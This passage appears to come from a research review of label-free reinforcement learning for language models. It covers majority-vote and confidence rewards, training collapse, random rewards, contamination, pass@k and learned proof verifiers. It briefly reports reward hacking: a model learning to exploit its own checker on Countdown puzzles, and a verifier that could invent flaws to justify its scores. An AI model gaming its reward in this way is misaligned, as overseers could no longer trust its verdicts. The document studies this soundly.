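He et al. compared single answers from a trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the untrained model's most common answer among 1,024 samples per question. The trained model's answers were right 68.1 per cent of the time, and the untrained model's most common answers 50.8 per cent. (The paper gives the test as AIME 2024, but the trained model's score is the one Zuo et al. report for AMC.) He et al. conclude that training let the model solve more problems, and did not just make its answers more consistent. At the very least, training must have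 changed which answer was most common on some questions. The theorem does not allow for such changes because it leaves out the effect of shared weights.

Much of the change may have been in how the model formatted its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9 per cent of the easiest MATH500 problems right and 22.3 per cent of the hardest. With so small a gap, the model was probably failing for reasons other than the mathematics. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, so many of them probably hit the 3,072-token limit before they were finished. After training on these problems, its solutions averaged 624 tokens and it got 71.2 per cent right. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose to 39.2 per cent. Zuo and colleagues interpret this smaller gain as a sign that the model lacked the knowledge to learn from hard problems.

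This explanation is less convincing for models that had already learned to reason at length. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B improved from 51.7 to 69.2 per cent on AIME 2024, which is about five more of the 30 problems.

Zuo and colleagues also examined why training worked on problems where the vote was usually wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, the vote picked the right answer only 37 per cent of the time, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards matched those the true label would have given. They call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers varied so much that most differed from the answer that won the vote and correctly received no reward.

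A figure as high as 92 per cent doesn't show that the rewards favour right answers. Suppose that 11 of 64 answers agree on the wrong number, 3 are right and 50 are scattered errors. The 50 errors correctly receive no reward, so 78 per cent of the rewards are correct. But every positive reward goes to the same wrong answer, so the update makes that answer more likely. Lucky hits like these 50 may help a model to stop scattering its answers, but they don't direct it to the right one.

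### Early gains, then collapse

The method's success depends on how long training lasts. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on votes and once with rewards based on true labels, and tested it on three competitions. At first, training with votes worked as well as training with true labels, or better. Later, the share of answers that agreed with the vote kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried different sampling temperatures, batch sizes, penalties and numbers of samples, and nearly every combination eventually failed. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

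Confidence rewards failed in other ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, a bias that Huang and colleagues had also found. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word encouraged repetition, because a model can predict repeated text confidently. A reward for next-word predictions far from an even spread over the vocabulary degraded more slowly, as voting did.

To see what happens to a single answer, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, using the average log-probability of a solution as the reward. The greedy answer went from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, its correctness did not change, and the model became more certain of what it already tended to answer. In the two that improved, the sampled solution with the highest reward was usually right even though the greedy answer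 was wrong, so the model's confidence already favoured the right solution.

In the next experiment, He and colleagues picked six other problems on which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, trained a separate copy of the model on each, and tested each copy on the two problems that had improved. The result was more puzzling because training strengthened errors on the practice problems, yet the answers to both test problems went from wrong to right.

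A larger run gave a similar result. The experimenters selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won more than 40 per cent of 64 votes. One or two of the votes were right in a few early training steps, and none were right after 100 steps. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

A wrong answer to one problem contains no information about the right answer to another, so the model must already have had what it needed to solve the test problems. This supports the idea that training can draw on existing abilities. But correct judgements about the training problems cannot have drawn out those abilities, because the model made almost none. A general increase in confidence would be enough to explain the first result, since the model was already more confident in the right solutions to both test problems. In the larger run, shorter or better-organised solutions could also have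 contributed. Even random rewards can improve some models. A higher benchmark score after self-rewarded training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from recognising right answers.

### Why more problems can make training fail

More training data made the method less stable, though it usually has the opposite effect. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The pattern was the same when the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems were repeated from three random starts. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable, and it improved the score on AIME 2024. They suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32.

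Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more detailed explanation. In a simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the log-odds of plus on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ is specific to that problem, while v is a tendency shared by all problems, such as a preference for short answers or for a particular number. The coupling λ sets how strongly v affects each problem. A vote on a problem changes both uᵢ and v.

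If the model leans towards plus on some problems and towards minus on as many others, their effects on v cancel out. By chance, though, one side will sometimes get slightly more votes. This tips some nearly balanced problems towards that side, and their votes then push v further in the same direction. Meanwhile, the model's separate preference on each problem is also getting stronger. With three samples per vote, a problem stops amplifying the common tendency once the probability of its more likely answer rises above about 79 per cent.

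Whether the model collapses depends on which process is faster. With N problems, each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives signal from every vote. A few problems settle on their own answers before the common tendency has grown much. With many problems, each one comes up so rarely that it stays undecided for longer. The critical number of problems is roughly

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

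where δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance and G is larger when the problems start out less decided. In simulations with λ at 0.1 and each preferred answer starting at 62 per cent, the threshold was about 536 problems. Doubling λ would cut it to roughly a fifth.

Ding also tested the idea on a small network that had to say whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding built one version in which no common tendency could affect all the answers. It never collapsed, but adding such a tendency back caused collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a small network, although nobody has yet shown that it explains the failures of large language models. Predictions of collapse from the network's initial state were right in 71 per cent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Rewarding the network for a balance of plus and minus answers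 stopped it from giving the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers came to follow another pattern unrelated to the task.

### What a few outside labels change

Wrong votes appear to cause the damage in language models too. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with true labels, with all the votes, and with only the correct votes. With all the votes, performance followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling sharply, and the accuracy of the votes declined before the fall. Removing the wrong votes kept training stable, because each wrong vote makes the next one more likely to be wrong.

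Finding every wrong vote requires the correct answer to every problem, so Wang and colleagues looked for a method that needs true labels for only 20 per cent of them. To choose which problems to label, they compare the advantages that a vote gives to the sampled answers with those that the true label would give. Suppose four of eight answers agree on a wrong number, three are right and one gives a different wrong number. The vote gives the four an advantage of +1 each and the rest −1. The true label would give +1.29 to each right answer and −0.77 to each wrong one. The distance between the two lists of advantages is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7.

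If none of the eight answers is right, the true label makes every advantage zero, and the distance is only 2.8. Obtaining the label then prevents the harm the vote would do, but there is no right answer to reward. Labels are therefore most valuable where the model already gives the right answer but a wrong one gets more votes. In those cases, they work mainly by reweighting the answers the model already gives.

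The distance depends on the true label, so the method has to predict the distance. It uses two small classifiers, whose inputs are the network's internal activity (as with a probe), the spread of its answers and their length. One estimates which votes are reliable, and the other estimates which of the remaining problems most need a label. Training uses the votes predicted to be reliable and the labels obtained, and drops the other problems. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on six sets of mathematics problems.

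| Model | Untrained | Votes alone | Votes and random labels (20%) | Votes and chosen labels (20%) | All labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Labelling a random fifth of the problems brought almost no benefit, because wrong votes on the rest continued to harm training. Training on only the labelled problems worked better than also including the rest with their votes. Part of the improvement in the runs where the problems to label were chosen, rather than drawn at random, therefore probably came from dropping unreliable votes. A fifth of the training set is also about 3,400 problems, which is not that few labels.

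Other work tries to make the vote safer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, and marking some other answers as wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards information because a narrow win and a unanimous one produce the same label. Both ideas should help when the model is unsure, but neither can correct an error that the model makes almost every time. Correcting such an error requires evidence from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses an external tool to overturn popular but false answers.

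### Where votes are worth using

Votes work best when right answers agree and wrong ones differ from each other. This is common in mathematics, where there are many ways to make a mistake but correct solutions all end in the same number. Votes can then be almost as good as labels. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, its accuracy rose nearly as fast with votes as with the true answers to the same questions. Voting requires only computation, so it suits a user with a small set of unlabelled problems and a model that already does fairly well on them.

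A model's wrong answers to factual questions are more likely to match each other. For example, it may name Sydney as Australia's capital in most of its samples. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, choosing the most common answer raised accuracy on factual questions by less than one percentage point. Training on such votes could gain no more than that unless learning from one question improved answers to others. Changes on GPQA, which requires specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, were also modest, from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9 for the models in the table.

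The user still has to know whether the model's confidence can be trusted. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) notes that the field lacks a formal account of when it can. One practical test, proposed by He and colleagues, is to train the model on majority votes among its own answers, with aggressive settings, and count the steps until it collapses. Among seven models, the count ranged from 14 to 195, and those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true labels. The test used less than a fifth of the computation of full training. Although He and colleagues say the test needs no labels, they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards match the true ones, which can't be measured without the correct answers.

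### Asking the model to check its own answer

He and colleagues also tested a reward based on explicit verdicts, using the Countdown puzzle, in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, one solution is 25 + 7 × 3. They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 4,000 puzzles.

The verification prompts, printed in the paper's appendix, gave the model one proposed expression, the available numbers and the target. The model had to check that the expression was valid arithmetic, used every number exactly once and equalled the target, then reply "True" or "False". It saw no reference solution and did not need one, because the numbers and the target are enough to check an answer.

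The paper is less clear about where the reward came from. It states in one sentence that a program with the true scoring rule computed the reward scores. However, He and colleagues also call the model's verdict the "proxy reward used during training" and report how often it matched the program's score. If the program had supplied the reward, the two would always have matched. Most likely, the model's verdicts served as the reward for its answers, while the program measured the results and supplied the reward in a separate comparison run.

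Training on the model's verdicts lasted longer and reached higher accuracy than training on its confidence. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues interpret as the model learning to exploit its own checker. The verdicts' accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50 per cent, while the share of correct solutions kept rising.

The smaller base model improved when the checking prompt told it to reject missing or invalid expressions at once and not to look for its own solution, but not when the prompt was a shorter list of checks. The instruction-tuned version of the same model improved with either prompt and rose from just above 60 per cent to more than 80.

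He et al. class this reward as external, together with compilers and proof checkers, and argue that external checks stay equally reliable as a model improves. That is true of programs, but a model's verdict depends on its abilities, as the temporary drop in accuracy shows. The experiment shows that an explicit check can be a better reward than confidence when checking is easy. However, it covered only one puzzle and two small models, and did not include majority voting. Success on Countdown, as on other puzzles, also reveals little about stored facts.

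### A checker trained on experts' scores

Models without special training are poor at checking mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that their model often labelled its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. These labels would have made a poor reward, so the researchers trained the verifier first.

Mathematical experts supplied the labels by scoring a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof and gave its own score, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's. With this reward alone, the verifier could have earned full marks by giving the right score and inventing flaws to justify it. The experts therefore rated the analyses too, and Shao and colleagues trained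 a second checker on those ratings to judge whether the reported flaws were real. Including the checker's ratings in the reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by that same checker, without making the verifier's scores less accurate.

They then trained a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response. Provided that the response followed the required format, the reward was

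0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |claimed score − proof score|) × quality of the assessment

with the proof score coming from the verifier. A worthless proof presented as perfect earns nothing, but admitting its flaws can earn 0.24. A proof with a score of 0.5 earns up to 0.62 if the model assesses it accurately, and at most 0.50 if the model claims it is perfect. The model therefore gains from being honest about a bad proof, and gains more from fixing it.

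As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds of training, the experimenters replaced human scoring with many automated analyses of each proof. They kept a criticism only if most of the second checks confirmed it. Human labels were still essential because the checkers had learned from them what to look for.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition on which the best human score was 90. Experts assessed these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the model's own assessment. Both training and a large search contributed to the results. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

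This is strong evidence that a learned verifier can guide a model to better proofs, but not that agreement training without labels would do the same, since the verdicts became a useful reward only after experts had taught the verifier to find errors. Shao and colleagues also did not separate abilities the model already had from those it learned from the experts' scores. Their test of self-assessment has a similar weakness. When the model chose the best of its 32 attempts at each problem, its choices scored well above the average attempt, but the scores came from the verifier whose standards it had learned to follow.

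## Tests that separate knowledge extraction from reformatting

The expected results of the tests in this table differ for extraction, reweighting, reformatting and new learning. New learning here includes what a model picks up from labels and from hints in the training material.

| Test | Extraction | Reweighting | Reformatting | New learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass@k at large k | Rises | Stays level or falls | Rises only under a strict grader | Rises where the outside information applies |
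| Right answers never sampled before training | Some become usual | Stay rare | Stay rare | Some become usual |
| Random or wrong judgements in place of the model's own | Gain disappears | Part of the gain may remain | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Training on answer format alone | Little gain | Little gain | Most of the gain | Little gain |
| Stored facts against missing facts | Only stored facts improve | Only facts the model often stated improve | Only facts it stated unreadably improve | Missing facts improve too |
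| New facts and new question forms | Other stored facts may improve, in any form | Improves where right answers were already common | Improves where the layout is the same | Taught facts improve in new forms, others do not |

Extraction and new learning predict nearly the same results in the first four rows, so telling them apart requires knowing which facts the model had already stored.

### Grading the same answers twice

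One test for reformatting is to grade the same outputs with different programs, which requires no further training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often improves a model's scores in other subjects too, and Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, used this test to measure how much of that improvement came from layout. Some of the grading programs were copied from public code, and most of these look first for an answer in a typeset box. Another program accepts a clearly stated answer anywhere. When asked about a runner's speed, one untrained model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained version put the letter B in a box. Both answers were right, but a grader that read only boxes gave credit only to the trained model.

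Across three multiple-choice benchmarks and four pairs of 7-billion-weight models, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public graders but 4.0 with Lyu's grader, so 82 per cent of the gain came from a change in layout. When language models read a sample of the outputs instead, the share was 77 per cent. The share depends heavily on the model and the task. It was almost nothing for a 32-billion-weight model trained by another recipe, and close to zero on mathematics problems with open answers, where the untrained models already used the box.

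Regrading can't recover an answer that a model never reached because it hit the length limit, so the test also needs a generous limit. The prompt matters too. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the markers that normally set out a conversation lowered Qwen models' scores before reinforcement learning. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without those markers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for similar problems by comparing the scores that several reinforcement-learning papers gave for models before training with official or standardised scores.

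Another control rewards a copy of the model for using the right layout, whether or not the answer is correct. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. The 13.8-point gain may not come from layout alone, because learning to end with a boxed answer may also change how the model reasons.

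### Rewards that carry no information

In the best-known result from *Spurious Rewards*, the same model gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark when a coin toss decided which answers to reward. Rewarding wrong answers added 24.1 points, and majority voting added 27.1, only 5.7 more than the coin toss. Someone who had run only the voting experiment could easily have credited the whole gain to agreement among the model's answers.

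Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues propose that the training algorithm itself biases the updates. It caps how far the probability of a token can rise in one round, usually at a fifth above its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, but for a token at 0.85 the cap would be 1.02, so it has no effect. Random updates then tend to strengthen outputs that the model was already likely to produce. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions as computer code that it does not run, and these solutions are more often correct. Training with random rewards raised their share from 65 to over 90 per cent. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from random rewards, and in *Mirage or Method?* (2025) uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic task.

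In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the role of the cap. It affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the model often did better without it. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, though less harm does not by itself explain a gain. In their experiments, a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions also gained, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when they trained it on harder problems.

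*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) shows that the starting model matters even when the answers and rewards are identical. It compares two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of main pretraining and one from just after the start of a further stage on selected, higher-quality text. Both trained on the same stored answers, with rewards set by the same coin tosses. With the earlier version's answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. With the later version's answers, it gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9.

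They also replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem and end with a number in a set format. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 per cent. Random tokens cannot teach mathematics, so the successful runs must have made better use of something the model already had, although some of the gain may have come from formatting, which the instruction also specified. The best runs exaggerate the effect, because selecting them requires an answer key. In the experiment with stored answers, one run rose from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent in a group whose average gain was 4.5 points.

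Mao and colleagues propose random-reward training to detect dormant abilities, since random rewards cannot supply the answers, whereas a probe's training labels might. If a model gains as much from random judgements as from its own, the gain may still come from abilities it already had, but its own judgements did not draw them out. The summary published with *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as a routine control, along with tests on several model families.

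### Test questions the model has already seen

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, may also explain Qwen's gains. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 per cent, although it had not seen the whole question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. Qwen completed 42 per cent of the AMC problems and 20 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, but none from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, a newer collection.

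Zuo and colleagues reported the largest gains from majority voting for this same model, on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. Contamination makes those gains poor evidence of better reasoning, though it doesn't prove that they came from memory. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Rewards for accuracy improved Qwen steadily, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that contamination explains the success of random rewards. But Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated problems, which suggests that contamination can't be the whole explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues' results with a distilled Llama model are weaker evidence of this, since they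 report contamination in both the model it started from and the one it learned from.

When a model starts to give a memorised answer only after training, that counts as knowledge extraction. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, traced such answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B to particular layers of the network, and could strengthen or suppress them by changing the activity there. Training with uninformative rewards had drawn out stored answers to particular test questions, not the mathematical skill that the benchmark should measure. The model also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, with gains on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues suspect that this improvement came from better-organised solutions.

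### What a large number of attempts can reveal

If training only reweights answers, its benefit should disappear when the model has enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in models trained with true labels on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions instead raised its success rate at every number of attempts,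 as expected if it had learned something new.

Guessing can also raise scores when k is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The untrained model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school problems and to five of six AIME problems. The untrained models also caught up in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Guessing is therefore not the main reason they caught up, though six AIME problems is a very small sample.

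*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes this. Its experiments counted an answer only if another language model approved the reasoning, which removed many of the untrained model's successes. However, *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports that such judges mostly respond to whether the final answer matches the written steps and often miss errors in those steps. With newer models, the stricter measure gave almost the same results as ordinary pass@k.

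*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting the problems that a model solves in at least a set share of its attempts. With a threshold of 10 per cent, a problem that the model guesses correctly once in a thousand attempts would not count. But reweighting answers the model already gives can also raise a correct one from 5 per cent of attempts to 50 per cent, so this measure is better suited to measuring reliability than to finding out what training added.

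Pass@k can also fall overall even when a model has learned to solve some new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that training usually samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, 256 attempts would almost certainly include a right one, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through their training problems, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

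They found that some problems with no right answer in 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's. The drop that Yue and colleagues measured therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning adds nothing. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems a model can no longer solve after training, as well as its final score. The developers of a method called ProRL also reply that earlier experiments stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

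### Answers that had never turned up

A right answer that first appears after training does not by itself rule out reweighting, because earlier samples may have missed it by chance. If the untrained model gives the answer with a probability of 0.2 per cent, 256 samples will miss it 60 per cent of the time, and another 256 would find it 40 per cent of the time. The test therefore needs a second round of samples from the untrained model to show how many "new" answers appear by chance. For a short factual answer, a researcher can instead compute the probability of the right name directly by adding up the probabilities of its common wordings. This is impractical for a long mathematical solution, which can be written in too many ways.

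Results in mathematics are also harder to interpret because, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* points out, the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time, it completes the solution about six times in a million. If practice on easier problems raised that to 80 per cent per step, the model would complete the solution 11 per cent of the time. Training would only have made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model would now find a solution that no realistic number of samples would have found before. Recalling a person's name doesn't require such a chain, so if a model goes from almost never giving the right name to usually giving it, that is clearer evidence of extraction or new learning.

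### Knowing what the model had stored

Researchers can use a probe before training to see which facts a model has stored, but training may change the activity that the probe reads. A probe trained beforehand could fail even though the information is still there, and one trained afterward could pick up information that training added.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, give some evidence that this activity can be stable. They fitted probes to OLMo-2-1B at 13 points during reinforcement learning to detect arithmetic errors inserted into solutions. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, where guessing scores 0.5. The same method easily distinguished early from late versions of the model at the final answer (0.93), but could barely distinguish them during the reasoning.

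They infer that one probe could serve throughout training, but they fitted a new probe each time, which does not test this. Their earliest version of the model had already been through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and its accuracy rose by only 3.3 points afterwards, so larger changes might affect a probe more. They take a rise in pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent as proof that the knowledge was there from the start, but that rise is three problems out of 128 and could also have come from new learning. A safer test would use both the old probe and a newly fitted one, and would include facts the model never learned, on which both probes should score no better than chance.

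Improvement on new questions can also be misleading, because better formatting carries over to them too. Even a real improvement may not depend on good judgement, since He and colleagues found gains on other problems after training on wrong majority votes.

### Which tests the training studies ran

In the table below, "pass" means a result favours extraction over reweighting and reformatting, and "fail" means the opposite. "Unclear" marks a related comparison that does not settle the question.

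| Training study | Large k | Never-sampled answers | Uninformative judgements | Format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues: filtered answers | Fail | Not run | Not run | Mixed |
| Li and colleagues: matching answers and verdicts | Not run | Not run | Pass for personas, fail for trivia | Pass for personas, fail for trivia |
| Rodriguez and colleagues: answers follow verdicts | Not run | Not run | Not run | Pass for category words |
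| *Learning to Self-Verify*: rewards for judging | Not run | Not run | Not run | Unclear |
| Altinisik and colleagues: checking before answering | Not run | Not run | Unclear | Unclear |
| Zuo and colleagues: majority votes | Unclear | Unclear | Mostly fail, in the *Spurious Rewards* runs | Unclear |
| He and colleagues: majority votes | Unclear | Unclear | Fail | Unclear |
| He and colleagues: verdicts on puzzles | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |

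None of these studies established which facts its model had stored, so none could compare stored facts with missing ones or check whether training on some stored facts brought out others.

### An experiment that would settle more

Teaching a model invented facts would solve that problem. An experimenter could then begin agreement training at the stage Davidson and colleagues found, when models can verify such facts but state almost none of them.

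Suppose an experimenter invents 900 facts, each with a made-up name as its answer, and teaches the model 600 of them. The names that answer the other 300 appear in unrelated sentences, so that they are just as familiar to the model as the taught answers. The experimenter stops teaching when the model can reliably tell right names from wrong ones but states fewer than 2 per cent of the right names itself. The wrong names should be answers to other invented facts, and some should appear in the same sentences as the subject of the question, so that the model can't identify the right name just by having seen it with the subject.

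The experimenter then randomly splits the 600 taught facts in half and leaves one half untouched. For each fact in the other half, and for all 300 untaught facts, the model rates 20 candidate names supplied by the experimenter. Each list includes the right name, but every name appears equally often across all the lists, so the model can't use frequency to identify the right one. Training then makes the highest-rated name more probable as an answer to the open question. Training on every accepted name would work badly, because a model that accepts 80 per cent of right names and 10 per cent of wrong ones would accept, on average, 0.8 right names and 1.9 wrong ones per list.

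A second copy of the model gets the same training, except that a random draw from each list replaces the model's choice. A third copy only practises the answer format on well-known facts. All copies then answer questions in the original wording and in wordings not used in training, and a lenient grader scores the answers. The experimenter also computes the probability of each correct name before and after training. The experimenter needs several runs from different random starts because the runs by Mao and colleagues varied so much.

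**All the numbers in the next table are invented.** They show the percentage of right answers each outcome might produce if the model started at 1 per cent on taught facts and zero on untaught ones. A model that learned a random name from each list would score 5 per cent.

| Outcome | Own verdicts: trained half | Own verdicts: untouched half | Own verdicts: untaught facts | Random verdicts: trained half | Random verdicts: untouched half |
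| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction, only of the facts it judged | 60 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Extraction that spreads to other stored facts | 60 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Reweighting of names it already sampled | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reformatting, under a strict grader | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| New learning, because the lists give answers away | 60 | 1 | 40 | 5 | 1 |

The 60 per cent figure assumes that the model rates the right name highest on 60 per cent of the questions. If the gain came from reweighting, nearly all of it would come from the names that were most probable at the start. If it came from reformatting, the copy that practised only the format would improve too, and there would be no gain under the lenient grader. With 300 facts in each half, a score of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about five points, so chance would not explain a difference between 30 and 1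 per cent.

The first outcome would have limited practical value, because someone would still have to supply a list that includes the right name. Extraction that spreads would be much more useful, because it would reach facts for which nobody has a candidate list.

Facts planted in a short round of fine-tuning may be easier or harder to bring out than those a model learned in pretraining. The experimenter could therefore repeat the test with facts that the model could once state but no longer can after training on unrelated text. Davidson and colleagues found that the ability to verify facts outlasts the ability to generate them in this case too. If the model judged both kinds of fact accurately but agreement training brought out neither, the obstacle would be turning judgments into answers, not a lack of stored knowledge.
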